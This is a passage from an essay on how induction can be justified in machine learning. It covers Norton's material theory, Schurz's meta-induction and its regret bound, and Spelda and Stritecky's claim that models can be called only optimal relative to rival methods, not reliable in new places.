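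This is an advantage in a new place, where there may be no record to consult. Suppose agronomists know how much warmth wheat needs to ripen, and weather stations show how warm each northern valley has been. In a valley that was warm enough by mid-July, the wheat will have yellowed, so a greenness of 0.6 indicates maize, as it did in the old county. In a cooler valley the wheat will still be green, so the same reading doesn't indicate maize and people should not use the rule. They can therefore decide whether to use the rule in each valley before anyone visits a field.

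Unlike Hume's argument, Norton's theory can therefore separate safe extensions from risky ones, and it does so by facts rather than distance. It also fits some earlier cases. Relative humidity worked as an input in a warmer climate because the physics of saturation is the same there. Greenland's oxygen relation probably failed for the ice age because the snow fell in different seasons.

The theory's weak point, as the Greenland case also shows, is that somebody has to know that the facts hold in the new place. Northern farmers may sow a wheat variety that needs more warmth. Assuming that their wheat ripens like the wheat agronomists have studied is another induction, and it needs facts of its own. Bakshi reports that Norton compares such facts to the stones of an arch, because each has good evidence behind it and helps support the others. But a sceptic can ask why the whole set of facts should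 hold in a place nobody has observed. Bakshi adds that Norton is only trying to distinguish good scientific inductions from bad ones, not to answer Hume.

Sterkenburg thinks Norton goes too far in leaving no role for general learning rules. He argues that Bayes' rule has a justification that doesn't depend on the subject, and that beliefs about the subject enter through the prior. Similarly, the developer of the maize rule uses a general procedure to pick the cut-off, but relies on knowledge of farming to choose warmth as an input.

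Spelda (2024), in *Why and how to construct an epistemic justification of machine learning?*, applies Norton's theory to neural networks. Many rules fit the same training data, and developers narrow the choice with complexity regularisation, which favours simpler rules. Spelda argues that regularisation is justified when it ties the risk of error to facts about the domain. His main example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task about as well if trained alone.

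However, the argument applies to a shuffled set of observations from one fixed distribution. It therefore supports the model's inference from training data to held-out data, but not the human inference to a new place. Spelda gives separate roles to Norton's theory and a quite different justification, which relies on track records.

### The best method available

That other approach began with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted in the 1930s that nobody can show that induction is reliable. He tried to show instead that people can't do better. If the world is uniform, induction will succeed. If it isn't, Reichenbach thought, no other method will succeed either, so people lose nothing by using induction.

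The second half of the argument has a gap. In a world without regularities, a clairvoyant might still foresee everything. Reichenbach replied that an inductive thinker would notice the clairvoyant's success and start to follow the clairvoyant's predictions. But he didn't show that there is a strategy that can always find and follow a successful predictor.

Schurz has since supplied one, using results from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. He applies induction to methods instead of events, and calls this meta-induction. In each round, m methods make predictions, a forecaster sees them and makes a prediction of their own, and then everyone learns the outcome. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, and its score is 1 minus the loss. After n rounds, with Sᵢ for the total score of method i, the method's weight is

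wᵢ = exp(ηSᵢ), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)).

The forecaster's next prediction is the average of the methods' predictions, using these weights. Suppose two methods have scored 20 and 16 points in 24 rounds. Then η is 0.47, and the better method gets exp(0.47 × 4), or about 6.6, times the weight of the other. If the better method gives a field a 90% chance of being maize and the other gives it 30%, the forecaster predicts 82%.

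Spelda and Stritecky give the guarantee in this form:

best method's average score − forecaster's average score ≤ 1.78·√(ln m / n).

Schurz prints 1.77, a difference due to rounding. With ten methods, the limit is 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. For fewer than eight rounds, the limit exceeds 1, which is uninformative because scores lie between 0 and 1. Increasing the number of methods from ten to 1,000 raises the limit after 100 rounds to only 0.47.

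The proof reuses a step from Hoeffding's. Keep η fixed for simplicity, and let each weight be exp(−η × total loss), which leaves the methods' relative weights unchanged. The sum of the weights, W, starts at m. In each round, W is multiplied by the weighted mean of exp(−η × loss). By Hoeffding's step, this mean is at most exp(−η × weighted mean loss + η²/8). The loss function must be convex, meaning that an average prediction never has a larger loss than the average of the separate losses, so the forecaster's loss is no more than the weighted mean. If L is the forecaster's total loss after n rounds, W is at most m·exp(−ηL + nη²/8). But W includes the weight of the best method, so it is at least exp(−ηB), where B is that method's total loss. Combining the two gives

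L − B ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln m / n), where the average shortfall per round is at most 0.71·√(ln m / n). A forecaster who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance has to adjust η along the way, which raises the constant from 0.71 to 1.78.

Hoeffding's guarantee for a test score needs i.i.d. data, but this one doesn't. Its only probabilities are the forecaster's own weights, and it holds for any pattern of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses to make the forecaster do badly. It avoids Hume's circle because it doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past.

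The guarantee depends on the details of the rule. A forecaster who copies the method with the best record so far can do terribly. If there are two methods, and each time the one being copied is wrong and the other is right, the copier is always wrong even though each method is right about half the time. The weighted average avoids this by spreading the weight when records are close. It also requires predictions that can be averaged, such as probabilities. If the forecaster must name a single crop, they can pick one at random according to the weights, but the guarantee then applies only to their expected score, and only if the outcomes don't depend on the random choice.

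Schurz justifies ordinary induction in a second step. Scientific methods that project past patterns have a much better record than astrology or prophecy, so meta-induction favours them. He argues that this appeal to the record isn't circular, because he has already justified following records mathematically. His conclusion is about optimality rather than reliability, since ordinary induction may do badly in future, and meta-induction is guaranteed only to do nearly as well, over many rounds, as the best method it could have followed.

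### From reliability to optimality

Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the train-test contract can rest only on optimality. To call a model reliable in a new place, people would have to justify the uniformity assumption, and every attempt is either circular in the way Hume described or relies on another assumption, such as i.i.d. data. Spelda and Stritecky therefore replace the assumption with a record of how well each model did in use. Developers use this record to choose, by Schurz's rule, among methods of producing a model, such as ordinary training or invariant risk minimisation. Each new target counts as one round.

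They see public leaderboards as the start of such a record and want them to spread, because meta-induction works less well when results stay private. But most leaderboards list test scores, and the rule needs results from actual use. With a full record, a developer could say that no method on the list would have done much better over all the targets so far than the rule for choosing among them, but could not promise that a model will be right 85% of the time in the north.

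Even this is impossible for the places and times that concern Spelda and Stritecky most, because nobody can observe an outcome there and use it to update the record. They accept that local or simulated data then replace the missing outcomes. The reconstructions of black holes and ancient climates are optimal only relative to the present that people can observe.

The bound limits the forecaster's average shortfall against the best method over scored rounds. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the total shortfall can still reach 270 points, so the forecaster could fail completely on any one target where the best method succeeds. A target that nobody ever scores isn't part of the average, so thousands of results from southern counties place no limit on the error in an unscored northern one.

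The best available method may also be poor. If ten methods each answer yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, meta-induction guarantees a success rate of about 47% after 10,000 rounds. Schurz says that meta-induction can't succeed without competent candidate methods, and that people should use it on top of whatever methods they have while they look for better ones.

When simulations replace the missing outcomes, the ranking can be precise but irrelevant. In the four-pixel example, the model that outputs the stripe would still rank first even if the real object were grey. Calling a method "optimal regarding the observable present" therefore adds little to its held-out score beyond a comparison with rival methods. Spelda and Stritecky accurately say "merely optimal", but readers who don't realize that "optimal" is relative to those rivals could take it for a much stronger claim.

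They reply that when outcomes arrive late, the chosen methods may fall further behind the best one during the wait. But the long-run guarantee returns once the outcomes come in, provided that people keep the records public and keep updating them over long periods.

The reply is correct, but the long run can be very long. Suppose a team issues one forecast a year, each for 30 years ahead. A simple way to keep the guarantee is to divide the forecasts into 30 series, so that each forecast's outcome is known before the next one in its series is due. With ten methods, the limit falls to 0.27 once every series has 100 scored forecasts, which takes about 3,000 years.

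Some predictions about new places and times can be checked later. For example, a telescope in orbit could one day test the thin ring in PRIMO's black hole image. But no one took thermometer readings during the last ice age, so a model's temperature estimates for that period can never be checked against direct measurements. The reply that treats new settings as delayed tests therefore covers only cases where the result eventually arrives.

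### Equal records and new methods

Bakshi accepts Schurz's mathematics but disputes the second step. The objection is a version of Goodman's problem about emeralds, applied to prediction methods. At any moment, some methods have made exactly the same predictions as ordinary induction so far but will depart from it in the next round or a later one. Meta-induction gives these methods the same weight as ordinary induction because they have the same record. Bakshi concludes that meta-induction can't single out ordinary induction, even for now.

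Machine learning has less artificial examples, such as the climate emulators that had similar historical scores but disagreed about a warmer world.

Schurz answers this kind of objection by saying that his claim concerns methods people have actually used, and that nobody has used one with an arbitrary switching date. He adds that meta-induction can handle switching methods anyway, and needs records only for the basic methods, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

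With two basic rules and at most one switch between them, there are 200 possible methods over 100 rounds. Including them all raises the bound from about 0.15 to 0.41. Over 10,000 rounds there are 20,000 such methods, but the bound rises only from about 0.015 to 0.056. A forecaster who keeps receiving outcomes can therefore include strange methods without raising the bound much.

The next prediction is harder to justify. Schurz points out, against a different proposal, that if methods may switch at any time and any number of times, as many of them will predict one outcome as the other. Getting a definite answer therefore requires leaving most of them out. According to Bakshi, Schurz's 2019 book does this by preferring methods that a short computer program can describe. Bakshi objects that expecting simple methods to succeed is itself an assumption about the world, the kind that meta-induction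 was supposed to avoid. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* makes the more general point that any procedure for deciding whether a set of assumptions is adequate also needs justifying.

Bakshi seems to be right about simplicity, but how serious a problem this is depends on whether we observe the outcomes. A method that switches at the wrong moment soon loses its weight when we do, but in a place nobody can observe, no new evidence can separate two methods with equal records.

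Bakshi also asks how anyone can check induction's record before saying which method counts as induction. Schurz and Paul Thorn suggested that Norton's theory could identify the method for each subject. Bakshi thinks the two theories conflict, because meta-induction judges a method entirely by its record and Norton gives the record no role. Curie's inference was good by Norton's standard at a time when meta-induction gave no reason to favour it. This conflict is a serious problem for a single theory of induction, but it matters less to someone using a model, who can consult records where they exist and look for local facts where they don't.

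Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing pool of methods, since people keep inventing new ways to predict. Schurz cites a theorem that covers pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. The bound is for a fixed pool, but it suggests why the growth rate matters. If the number of methods doubles every round, ln m / n stays at 0.69 and the bound never falls below 1.48. If one method joins each round, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 0.054.

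Machine learning may be closer to the bad case than this sounds. Developers release new models constantly, while scored results from new regions accumulate slowly. A new model has no track record, and although testers can run it on old targets, its training data may have included the outcomes.

Sterkenburg's companion article, also called *The meta-inductive justification of induction*, finds that the argument achieves a lot but justifies only sticking with induction for now. The argument also relies on the strong claim that there is something like a scientific method of prediction, with a significantly better record than its rivals. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, responds with a version of meta-induction meant to support general claims as well as the next prediction. A justification "for now" is enough for a weather centre, which can switch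 models when tomorrow's outcomes arrive. But a scientist who publishes a map of ice-age temperatures makes thousands of predictions at once, and may never receive an outcome that shows which ones to change.
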